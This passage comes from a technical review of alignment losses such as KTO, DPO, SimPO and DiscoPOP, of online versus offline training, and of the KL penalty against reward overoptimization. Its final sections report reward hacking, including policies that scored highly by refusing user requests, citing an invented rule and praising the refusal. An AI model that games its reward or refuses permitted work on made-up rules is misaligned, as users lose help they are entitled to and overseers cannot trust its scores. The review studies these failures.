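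The identity function is a less clean test than it looks because it removes three ingredients at once. Without the curve, every example has equal weight in the gradient, however far its log-ratio is from $z_0$, so the reference point and the reference policy drop out too. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses the resulting method without appealing to psychology. Lowering the log-probability of bad responses has no natural stopping point, unlike raising that of good ones, and on a fixed dataset it eventually ruins the model. The damage here was uneven, however, since the same model still beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. BBH counts only exact matches, so a change in answer format could account for some of the fall.

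A much gentler curve also worked. With $\beta=0.01$ the curve is ten times as wide, and so closer to a straight line over any given range, but the model still scored 54.0 on GSM8K and 49.8 on BBH. The loss seems to depend more on limiting the influence of extreme examples than on any particular degree of curvature.

### Loss aversion

Ethayarajh and colleagues also held $\lambda_U$ at 1 and varied $\lambda_D$. A $\lambda_D$ of 0.5 makes losses count twice as much as gains, which is close to the human ratio of 2.25.

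| Weight on good responses | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.0 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 43.0 |
| BBH | 30.5 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 45.4 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.2 | 30.3 | 30.9 | 32.8 | 32.1 |

With losses weighted near the human ratio, the model's BBH score fell to 30.5, from 46.3 before this training. On GSM8K, though, doubling the weight on losses did less harm than doubling the weight on gains, and on HumanEval doubling either weight did slightly better than equal weights. But nothing in the table suggests that the method works because of loss aversion of human strength.

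After correcting for the number of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good responses 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, whereas human loss aversion would correspond to a ratio of 0.44. They chose this range by experiment, with 4:3 working best on a mixture of three datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback.

They suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and that a task such as preventing toxic output might call for heavier weights on losses. They did not test this. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) offers a different reason to favour gains, from reinforcement learning on data that another policy generated. The current policy learns little from failures it would not have produced, and shifting weight towards high-reward responses is mathematically equivalent to being pessimistic about rewards that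 the data do not determine. Training on fresh samples from the current policy could distinguish the two explanations. The best weights should move closer to equality if stale data are the reason for favouring gains, and stay the same if the benchmarks are.

Loss aversion is still the standard explanation for KTO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as KTO's insight, but lists default weights of 1.0 for both desirable and undesirable examples, which do not make losses count more than gains.

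### Tolerance of wrong labels

The ablations do support the S-shaped curve, but "KTO" itself contains another explanation for why it works. The size of the update from a good response is proportional to the slope of the curve. With $\beta=0.1$, a good response whose log-ratio is 50 below the reference point has a slope factor of 0.993 under the concave curve, which is nearly the maximum, and 0.007 under KTO's curve. For a good response 50 above the reference point, both factors are about 0.007. The curves differ mainly on examples where the policy strongly disagrees with the label, and many of those labels may be wrong. A model trained with KTO learns almost nothing from these examples, which protects it from noise, but it can also fail to learn from examples that are correct but difficult.

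There is an older mathematical result behind this. Write $\ell(z)$ for the loss on a good response, where $z=r-z_0$, and suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong. With equal weights, $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)=1$, so the average loss on a truly good response is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon$$

If the reference point stays fixed and fewer than half the labels are wrong, the errors shrink the loss and add a constant but do not change which policy is best. This follows from a symmetry in KTO's loss that DPO's logistic loss lacks. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) traces work on this symmetry in ordinary classification back to 2013.

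Loss aversion would break the symmetry. With 30 percent of labels wrong and equal weights, good responses still get an upward push and bad ones a downward push, each $0.7-0.3=0.4$ times as large as with correct labels. At the human ratio of 2.25, the upward push on a good response falls to $0.7-0.3\times2.25=0.025$, and the downward push on a bad one rises to $0.7\times2.25-0.3=1.275$. Training would then consist almost entirely of pushing bad responses down. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result, that when labelers contradict one another, a KTO update always favours the majority's choice, but their proof also assumes equal weights.

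If the advantage comes from tolerating noise, it should grow as labels get worse. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, tested this by flipping labels. Using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they kept DPO's pairs but replaced its logistic loss with a sigmoid loss, which has KTO's shape. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 3.0 points with the original labels (winning 63.3 percent of comparisons against 60.3) and by 5.2 points with 40 percent of them flipped (60.7 against 55.5). On Anthropic's dialogue data, the gap grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points. The experiment did not use KTO itself, and the sigmoid loss was ahead even before any flipping, perhaps because the original labels already contain errors. Still, prospect theory gives no reason to expect the gap to grow as more labels are flipped.

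Other researchers have derived the same ingredients without psychology. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, interpret the KTO loss as an estimate of total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With equal weights, training fits a score between 0 and 1 that is high on good responses and low on bad ones, and the largest possible gap between the two averages is this distance. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. It includes something very like a reference point, halfway between the average implicit rewards of good and bad responses, because this shift makes the loss a closer bound on DPO's.

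Nobody in this debate has measured the value people place on changes in a model's text, which is how prospect theory would explain why KTO works. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves say that a value curve fitted to gambles for money almost certainly differs from one that describes how people judge writing.

### Human-aware losses and dummy rewards

Ethayarajh and colleagues also make a broader claim about a class they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs to the class if it compares a response's log-ratio with a reference point and passes the difference through a function that never decreases. The function need not flatten out or treat losses differently from gains. PPO's clipped loss qualifies, and so does DPO, with the rejected response as its reference point.

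The KTO paper compared two human-aware losses, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two methods that don't meet its definition of a human-aware loss, on seven models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, though the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. The other two methods don't meet the definition because their losses vary even when the policy and the reference policy are identical. The experiment therefore compares losses that measure change from a reference policy with losses that don't, and it can't show that a resemblance to human judgment caused the difference in performance.

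The offline PPO baseline was deliberately crude. It used no learned reward model and instead gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected response −1. Unlike the random rewards in "Spurious Rewards", these dummy rewards still reflect the labelers' judgments, but they don't measure how much better one response is than another. The baseline matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B, where it did significantly worse, and it was sensitive to its settings.

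Matching DPO was easy in models of up to 7 billion parameters, because no method improved much on supervised fine-tuning at those sizes. The matches at 12 and 13 billion parameters are more informative, since they show that learned reward scores were unnecessary there. The baseline's failure to match DPO at 30 billion counts against the broader claim, because both methods are human-aware losses and belonging to that class cannot explain why one did better. Either a more specific feature of the loss matters at that size, or the baseline needed better tuning.

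### Clipping as a distortion of probability

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) draws on a part of prospect theory that KTO left out, which is that people tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. If a gamble offers a 60 percent chance of \$50 and a 20 percent chance of \$100, a person might weigh these as if they were 50 and 30 percent. Liu and colleagues argue that training should use responses in the proportions that people perceive. Fresh samples from the policy come closer to those proportions than a fixed dataset does, which would explain why online training usually works better than offline training. They also argue that clipping, which stops a token from affecting the update once its probability has changed too much, reproduces this distortion of probabilities.

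Their method makes two changes to an existing loss. Every few steps, it replaces the reference policy with the policy as it stood just before the latest update. It also clips each token's probability ratio, to between 0.22 and 4.48 in the main experiments, before the loss uses it. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three losses and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

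| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online | Online with Humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

The changes closed the gap between offline and online training, and the GRPO version trained more than six times as fast as online GRPO. But the result depended on the data. When the team trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on responses from a weaker model, Humanline raised the win rate from 48.6 to 56.3, well below the 66.5 from online training. In mathematics, a small Qwen model trained with Humanline reached the same accuracy, 59.3 percent, when it drew new samples 64 times less often.

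These are large practical gains, but the link to human perception is weak. The proof about clipping begins with a rule that discards a token if its probability ratio falls below a random threshold. The threshold's distribution depends on $\gamma$, which describes how strongly a person distorts probabilities and lies between 0 and 1 for most people. To turn the random threshold into a fixed clipping limit, Liu and colleagues generalize the distribution and let its parameters grow to infinity. The resulting clipping limit does not depend on the human value of $\gamma$, and the developer can set it to any number. The theorem shows that the family of rules is broad enough to include clipping, which would be true even if people did not distort probabilities.

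The ablations raise further doubts. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference policy, which the proof does not cover, although clipping was needed to close the rest of the gap. The random version, which is closer to the psychology, did no better than plain clipping. Liu and colleagues chose the clipping range by trying several, most of which performed about equally well.

A statistical account predicts much the same results. When the data come from another policy, comparing each update with a recent reference and capping the ratios keeps any one batch from moving the model too far. That should help in mathematics, where an automatic checker assigns the rewards and human perception is not involved. Liu and colleagues reply that mathematical reasoning is still expressed in human language, but this would make almost any result compatible with the theory. They also found that offline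 responses made poor training data when the reference policy assigned them very low probability, as both accounts predict.

The random version would allow a better test. Researchers could set $\gamma$ to the value measured in gambling experiments, then to values no person has, and see whether the human value produces the best model. Liu and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they list as an assumption that findings about money carry over to text.

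## Whether different derivations lead to different results

If the theory behind an alignment loss explained its success, losses with better theories should do better when everything else is equal. Published scores rarely show whether they do, because each new loss tends to be tested with its own starting model, data and tuning. Two studies from 2026 compared many losses under common conditions, and neither found that a better derivation gave a better model. Theory can also miss differences that do appear in practice. Online and offline training should produce the same model under ideal conditions, but online training usually produces a better one.

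### Losses with other rationales, or none

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) dropped DPO's reference policy in *SimPO*. Their score is the average log-probability per token, which they consider closer to what determines the text a model generates. The loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should win. Nothing in this loss measures distance from a reference policy, so DPO's derivation, which depends on a KL penalty, cannot explain why it works.

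*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) also uses no reference policy. It compares the odds of the two responses, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is a response's probability adjusted for length. It adds this comparison to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so one stage of training replaces two.

DiscoPOP has no derivation at all. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) prompted a language model to write new losses as code. They trained a model with each loss, measured its benchmark score, and put the score into the prompt for the next proposal. DiscoPOP was the best loss they found. If $z$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, the loss is

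$$(1-s)\,\ln(1+e^{-z})+s\,e^{-z},\qquad s=\sigma(z/0.05)$$

DiscoPOP blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one. Training starts at $z=0$, where the loss is 0.847. The loss is lower at $z=-0.1$ (0.787) and higher at $z=0.1$ (0.874), then falls to 0.740 at $z=0.3$. The first steps of training therefore push the policy slightly towards the rejected response. It is hard to imagine deriving this behaviour from a theory of preferences, yet DiscoPOP also did well on tasks that were not used in the search that found it.

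A loss can evidently work without a derivation, so a good score is only weak evidence for the derivation of any other loss. But the search that produced DiscoPOP still drew on theory. Each candidate loss received the same inputs as DPO, the log-probabilities of two responses under the policy and the reference policy, and the prompts included losses that people had derived. DiscoPOP is evidence that theory matters more for choosing which quantities to compare than for setting the exact shape of the loss curve.

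### Eight losses after tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) compared eight offline losses. Every method had a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning and a strength parameter $\beta$, and was tested at six or more values of $\beta$, usually with several learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

These changes mattered more than many of the differences between losses. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ORPO in its original one-stage form had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2. With fine-tuning as a separate stage, the win rate rose to 24.1 percent, close to DPO's 23.4 percent. A related loss called ASFT gained 43.4 points on a summarization task with a tuned $\beta$. Researchers who compared a tuned new loss with an untuned old one could easily have credited such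 a gain to the new loss's theory.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse. That is roughly right, but DPO did not always score highest, and the ranking of SimPO, ORPO, IPO and DPO depends on the test. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, SimPO scored 21.5 percent, ORPO 20.9, IPO 19.1 and DPO 19.0, all with overlapping error ranges. With Mistral 7B, IPO was best on AlpacaEval 2 but scored only 15.9 percent on ArenaHard, where SimPO led with 22.3.

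Pairwise and pointwise losses differ more clearly. A pairwise loss, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO or ORPO, depends only on the difference between two scores. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. Suppose the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected one 3. The pairwise logistic loss is 0.13, which leaves little pressure to change the scores. The pointwise version is 3.06, nearly all of it because the rejected response's score is above zero, even though the chosen response already scores higher.

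In the ArenaHard comparison with Llama, the four pointwise losses scored between 13.5 and 17.3, below all four pairwise ones. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, so the probability of the pointwise losses taking the bottom four places by chance is 1 in 70, or 0.014. Every measure at this model size gave the same probability, the lowest the test can produce. Results for a 3-billion-parameter model were mixed, and on the summarization task a pointwise loss had the highest score.

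The eight losses also differ in other ways, so a better comparison keeps the score the same and changes only whether the loss is pairwise. The table gives the average percent accuracy on six mathematics tests for two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Two more scores come from AlphaPO and the forward KL version of DPO.

| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
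| Odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

Pairwise training won every time, by up to 2.4 points, and Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice of score is secondary. Their results support this only among scores that already work well, and a derivation can also produce a score that works badly. At 14 billion parameters, training with DPO's usual score reached 32.8 percent, 4.4 points above the pairwise loss with the forward KL score. That gap is larger than any pairwise advantage in the table, though the forward KL runs at this size used only one learning rate.

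They suggest that pairwise losses do better because pointwise losses waste capacity. Some prompts may have high scores for every response. Training with a pointwise loss uses capacity to remove this bias, whereas in a pairwise loss it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. The waste should hurt most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, since easy tasks leave capacity to spare and hard ones leave too little to remove the bias. This post hoc reinterpretation has some support from small artificial networks, but "intermediate" has no independent definition. A good test would be to predict the size of the gap on a new task before training.

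### Twenty losses with default settings

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested more losses with far less computing, about 235 GPU-hours. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with DPO and five times with each of 19 variants, using preference pairs from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. DPO averaged 49.8 percent. No variant was significantly better after a correction for 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

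Li concludes that changing the loss function shifts scores by about one point, while changing the model size shifts them by about 50. The null result doesn't show that the effect of the loss is that small. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO with a p-value of 0.013, but the correction required a p-value below 0.0026. The paper states that five runs give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but that would take about 26 runs per method even without the correction. With five runs and a spread like DPO's, a true gain would have to be nearly eight points for the corrected test to detect it 80 percent of the time.

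A programming error makes the runs harder to interpret. The random seed never reached the code that shuffles the data, and for 12 of the 20 losses the final training loss was identical in all five runs. The accuracies of those runs still varied, although identical models with deterministic decoding should score the same, and the paper does not explain this. Li fixed the error and repeated five of the methods three times each. SimPO was still last, but every IPO run now beat every DPO run by at least 2.4 points, which suggests that the original runs may have missed real differences among the 20 losses. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions beat all four preference losses in the rerun, so this benchmark may also be a poor test of what preference losses are good for.

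SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, so a pair reaches the required margin only when the average log-probability per token is $\gamma/\beta=5$ higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. A typical token in the chosen response would have to be about 148 times as likely as one in the rejected response. Gorbatovski and colleagues report a recommended $\gamma/\beta$ of 0.5, which requires a factor of only about 1.6.

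The order reversed at 7 billion parameters, with SimPO first at 85.8 percent and DPO second at 83.9. All the runs at this size used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without it and found little difference. But that model usually failed to put its answers in the required format. Before training, it scored 10.7 percent under strict matching and 62.9 percent when the program accepted other formats, so the check mostly measured formatting.

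Formatting also affects the reversal. Under the more flexible matching, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters drops to 81.0 percent, behind DPO, IPO and KTO. Flexible matching can also cause scoring errors, for example when a model keeps writing after its answer. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not find the reversal either. Their tuned SimPO scored 78.9 percent on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 83.0 percent for DPO, though they started from a different version of the model and used different data.

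Li compares the results with those of another study. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) examined generative adversarial networks, image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. Many papers had proposed improved losses for them, but with enough tuning and repeated runs, most reached similar scores and none consistently beat the original. Gorbatovski and colleagues' study is more like the GAN study than Li's is, because they also tuned each method, whereas Li used default settings. But in their study, the pairwise advantage remained after tuning.

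### Why online and offline training should agree

Unlike DPO, online RLHF trains a reward model and uses it to score new responses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions this extra stage does not change the result.

In the earlier example with two equally likely responses and $\beta=1$, suppose 73 of 100 labelers prefer A. The best-fitting reward model has a reward gap of about 1, so the best policy chooses A 73 percent of the time. DPO fits the same labels directly and gets the same figure. The general proof uses the same reasoning, since if every available reward function corresponds to an available policy, both methods choose from the same candidates by the same criterion. The result holds for any amount of data, provided both methods find their exact optimum and the network can represent it.

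*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent, because DPO drops a constraint and so allows all of RLHF's solutions and some others. The difference is clearest for a response that the reference policy never produces. RLHF's KL penalty rules out such a response, but DPO's loss does not limit its probability if the response appears in no preference pair.

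Information theory also gives a reason to expect online training to do no better than offline training. The reward model learns only from the preference pairs, so its labels for fresh responses contain no new human judgments. By the data processing inequality, processing the pairs this way cannot add information about what people prefer.

### What fresh samples contribute

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training on four datasets, using a large preference model in place of human labelers. Both kinds of training used the same IPO loss and differed only in where the responses came from. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally gave a higher win rate, and its best result was higher on every dataset. It did better even though the researchers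 searched over settings for the offline runs and used one fixed configuration for the online runs.

Online training may do better than offline training because it sees a wider variety of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every response and label from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on this dataset in its original order reproduced the online run, but training on it in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on data from Chatbot Arena. Mild shuffling did no harm. Variety alone therefore can't explain the advantage, and with this loss it matters that the responses come from a policy close to the current one.

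Low-quality data was another possible explanation. But training offline on responses from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, produced a model only slightly better than the starting one. The theory of offline losses predicts a policy at least as good as the one that produced the data, but it assumes that the data could include any response.

They also tested whether offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad. Offline policies classified about 60 to 70 percent of the preference pairs correctly, and separate preference models did better. Online policies classified fewer than half correctly but still wrote better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy had little relation to the win rate.

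Two further tests limit the conclusion. Increasing policy size to as many as 11 billion parameters did not remove the gap, though on two of three tasks it greatly helped the runs on shuffled online data. And when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the better of two responses, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as training online. How much order matters depends on the loss, so order can't fully explain the gap.

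### The gap between generating and verifying

Swamy and colleagues removed more of the differences between online and offline training. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO for both. The reward model was the same network with one added layer, and it was trained on the same preference pairs as the offline policy. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Online training beat offline training by 10 to 12 points across several dataset sizes. It also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

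They then tried to rule out other explanations:

- If extra samples simply make optimization easier, more of them should help. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
- If reward models benefit more from varied data, narrow data should remove the advantage. With every response drawn from the starting policy, a round of online training still improved the offline policy.
- Better regularization towards the reference policy cannot account for a gap between two runs that use the same regularizer.

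Reward models predicted preferences more accurately than policies used as reward models, even on ordinary held-out pairs. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a gap between generating and verifying. In a maze, a verifier only has to check whether a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every square. If judging a summary is also simpler than writing one, a reward model can learn to do it from fewer examples. The reinforcement learning stage then has to search only the policies that are best for some simple reward. The 2026 version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* expresses this as a claim that online training needs less data than offline training.

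If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which are much simpler to write, and the online gain fell to about one point. They also replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. To judge by this measure, a model would have to know the human summary, so it could simply write that summary down. With this judge, online training brought no gain, although further offline training still helped a little.

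Both predictions came true, but other explanations predict the same results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of them, and the gap would also shrink if it were caused by poor coverage. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to predict the wording of a text that isn't in its input, so online training would fail under any explanation in which it depends on an accurate reward model.

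Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment also weakens the argument from information. The ordered and shuffled data contained the same information, yet one produced a much better policy on most datasets. Training does not extract all the information in its data, so fresh samples can help without adding any. Swamy and colleagues sampled all their responses before each round of training, so the gap they found does not depend on a constantly changing policy. The two studies may have measured different parts of the online advantage.

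### Newer evidence on reward models

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the explanation based on generating and verifying. They found that implicit reward models, the kind DPO trains, are usually less accurate on new data than ordinary reward models, even when both use the same network, data and loss. They attribute this to implicit reward models relying more heavily on superficial cues in individual tokens, which hurts them most when good answers use different words from those in training.

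They also argue that an implicit reward model can recognize a good answer without being able to generate one. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct and an incorrect proof equal probabilities, and the trained policy gives the correct proof a probability of one in a billion and the incorrect one a probability of one in a trillion. The implicit reward is then higher for the correct proof, even though the policy would almost never write it. Learning to judge in this way is therefore easier than learning to generate, so the difficulty of generation cannot by itself explain why implicit reward models judge badly. Online training may still benefit from a separate reward model, but not for the reason Swamy and colleagues propose.

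Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also point to the separate reward model. In experiments with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the reward model estimated the true preference probabilities and judged newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards did. Their method, DP3O, uses no fresh responses and replaces the fixed labels on an offline dataset with the reward model's estimated probabilities. It performed about as well as DPO repeated on fresh responses and took about 42 percent less training time.

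DP3O's success suggests that fresh samples are not indispensable. Humanline also closed most of the gap on some offline data, by updating the reference policy and clipping. DP3O's success fits the idea that a simple reward model is easier to learn, since copying that model's judgments steers the policy towards what is best for a simple reward. It fits the account based on token cues equally well. The estimated probabilities may also help because they replace single labels that make every preference look certain, which was the problem that led to IPO. Running DP3O with probabilities from an implicit reward model would show how much of the gain comes from having a separate reward model.

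When an automatic checker supplies the rewards, online training does gain information, because each new response gets a correct label. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code in this setting. Offline DPO trailed online GRPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points at 14 billion. But at the larger size, DPO matched a version of GRPO that takes several training steps on each batch of samples, while using less than a quarter of the compute. Part of online GRPO's remaining advantage therefore seems to require samples from the latest policy, much as in the shuffling experiment, and a better reward model would not supply those.

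## The KL penalty as protection against reward hacking

Developers use the KL penalty to limit reward hacking by keeping the policy close to the reference policy. The reward model learned from responses much like the reference policy's, so its scores become less reliable as training moves the policy away from it. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of response, the policy will learn to produce more responses of that kind.

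### How distance could cause reward errors

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give the rationale a formal version. Suppose the reward model's training responses came from the reference policy. Its average error on the trained policy's responses is then at most its root-mean-square error on the training distribution multiplied by

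$$C=\sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}}$$

The sum under the square root is one plus the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the earlier example, where training raised the probability of response A from 0.5 to 0.9, $C$ is 1.28, so the error can grow by at most 28 percent.

The theorem supports the idea that distance from the reference policy matters, but it measures that distance by chi-squared divergence rather than KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy gives one response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates that response by 1 point but scores every other response correctly. The reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.001. Under a policy that gives the response 10 percent of the time, the average error is 0.1, which is a hundred times larger and exactly what the bound allows.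 This policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 1.06, while its chi-squared divergence is about 10,000.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proves a bound that does use the KL divergence, but the bound has a second term that becomes very large if the reference policy sometimes produces responses with huge errors. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small error only if the reference policy does not produce such responses.

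Stopping training early also keeps the policy close to the reference, so a KL penalty is only useful if it does more than that. Without a penalty, the policy may drift in ways that don't raise its proxy reward. A penalty discourages such drift, so the policy should have a higher proxy reward at any given distance from the reference. If the proxy is accurate at that distance, the true reward should be higher too. The rationale therefore predicts that, of two policies equally far from the reference, the one trained with a penalty will have the higher true reward.

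### Overoptimization curves

To check this, researchers need to know the true reward, and asking people to judge every version of a policy is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained policies with PPO on a proxy's score and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

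The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Gao and colleagues fitted a similar curve to best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They chose that curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it at values up to 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

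Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, and half of the prediction came true. At a given distance, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was all error. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against distance, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it, much as stopping training there would. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

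KL divergence was also a poor measure of how much a policy had been optimized. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to reduce it. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which harmlessly increases KL divergence, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

Losses without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward and finds that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. DPO is derived from an objective that includes the KL penalty, but it still overoptimized.

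### Later tests of the penalty

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment with newer models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge. The proxy was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored responses from 0 to 9, and the policy was Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tried no KL penalty and penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar reward hacking every time.

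A large enough KL weight prevents hacking because it keeps the policy at the reference. The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows why ordinary weights can fail. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain hack once in a million responses, and the judge scores it 3 points above everything else. With a KL weight of $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the hack by $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$, so almost every response contains the hack. With $\beta=0.3$, the factor is about 22,000 and the hack appears in 2 percent of responses, but the stronger penalty also limits legitimate improvements. These numbers do not carry over directly to the experiment, because GRPO rescales the rewards and implementations sometimes compute the wrong gradient for the penalty.

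Policies trained with judges that reason before scoring also exploited the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. They got high scores by refusing the user's request, citing an invented rule against it and then praising the refusal. Experiments that use a gold model to detect reward hacking can therefore miss hacking to which the gold model also gives high scores.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) got better results from the penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with a learned reward model, and on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, with either a language model or a fixed rule judging the answers. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K, in percent. The last column shows their own method, gradient regularization.

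| Task and source of reward | Parameters | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, language model judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, language model judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
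| GSM8K, fixed rule | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rule | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The largest difference, 1.9 against 55.5 percent, is compatible with the idea that the penalty works like early stopping. Without regularization, the smaller model's accuracy on this task peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores rose, so stopping in time would have avoided some of the damage. The AlpacaFarm results are harder to explain this way, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of those runs early, based on win rates during training, and the penalty still added between 4 and 9 points. They also searched for the best penalty strength at each model size, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well. But a well-chosen penalty may sometimes do more than early stopping, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' caveat about settings.

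### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

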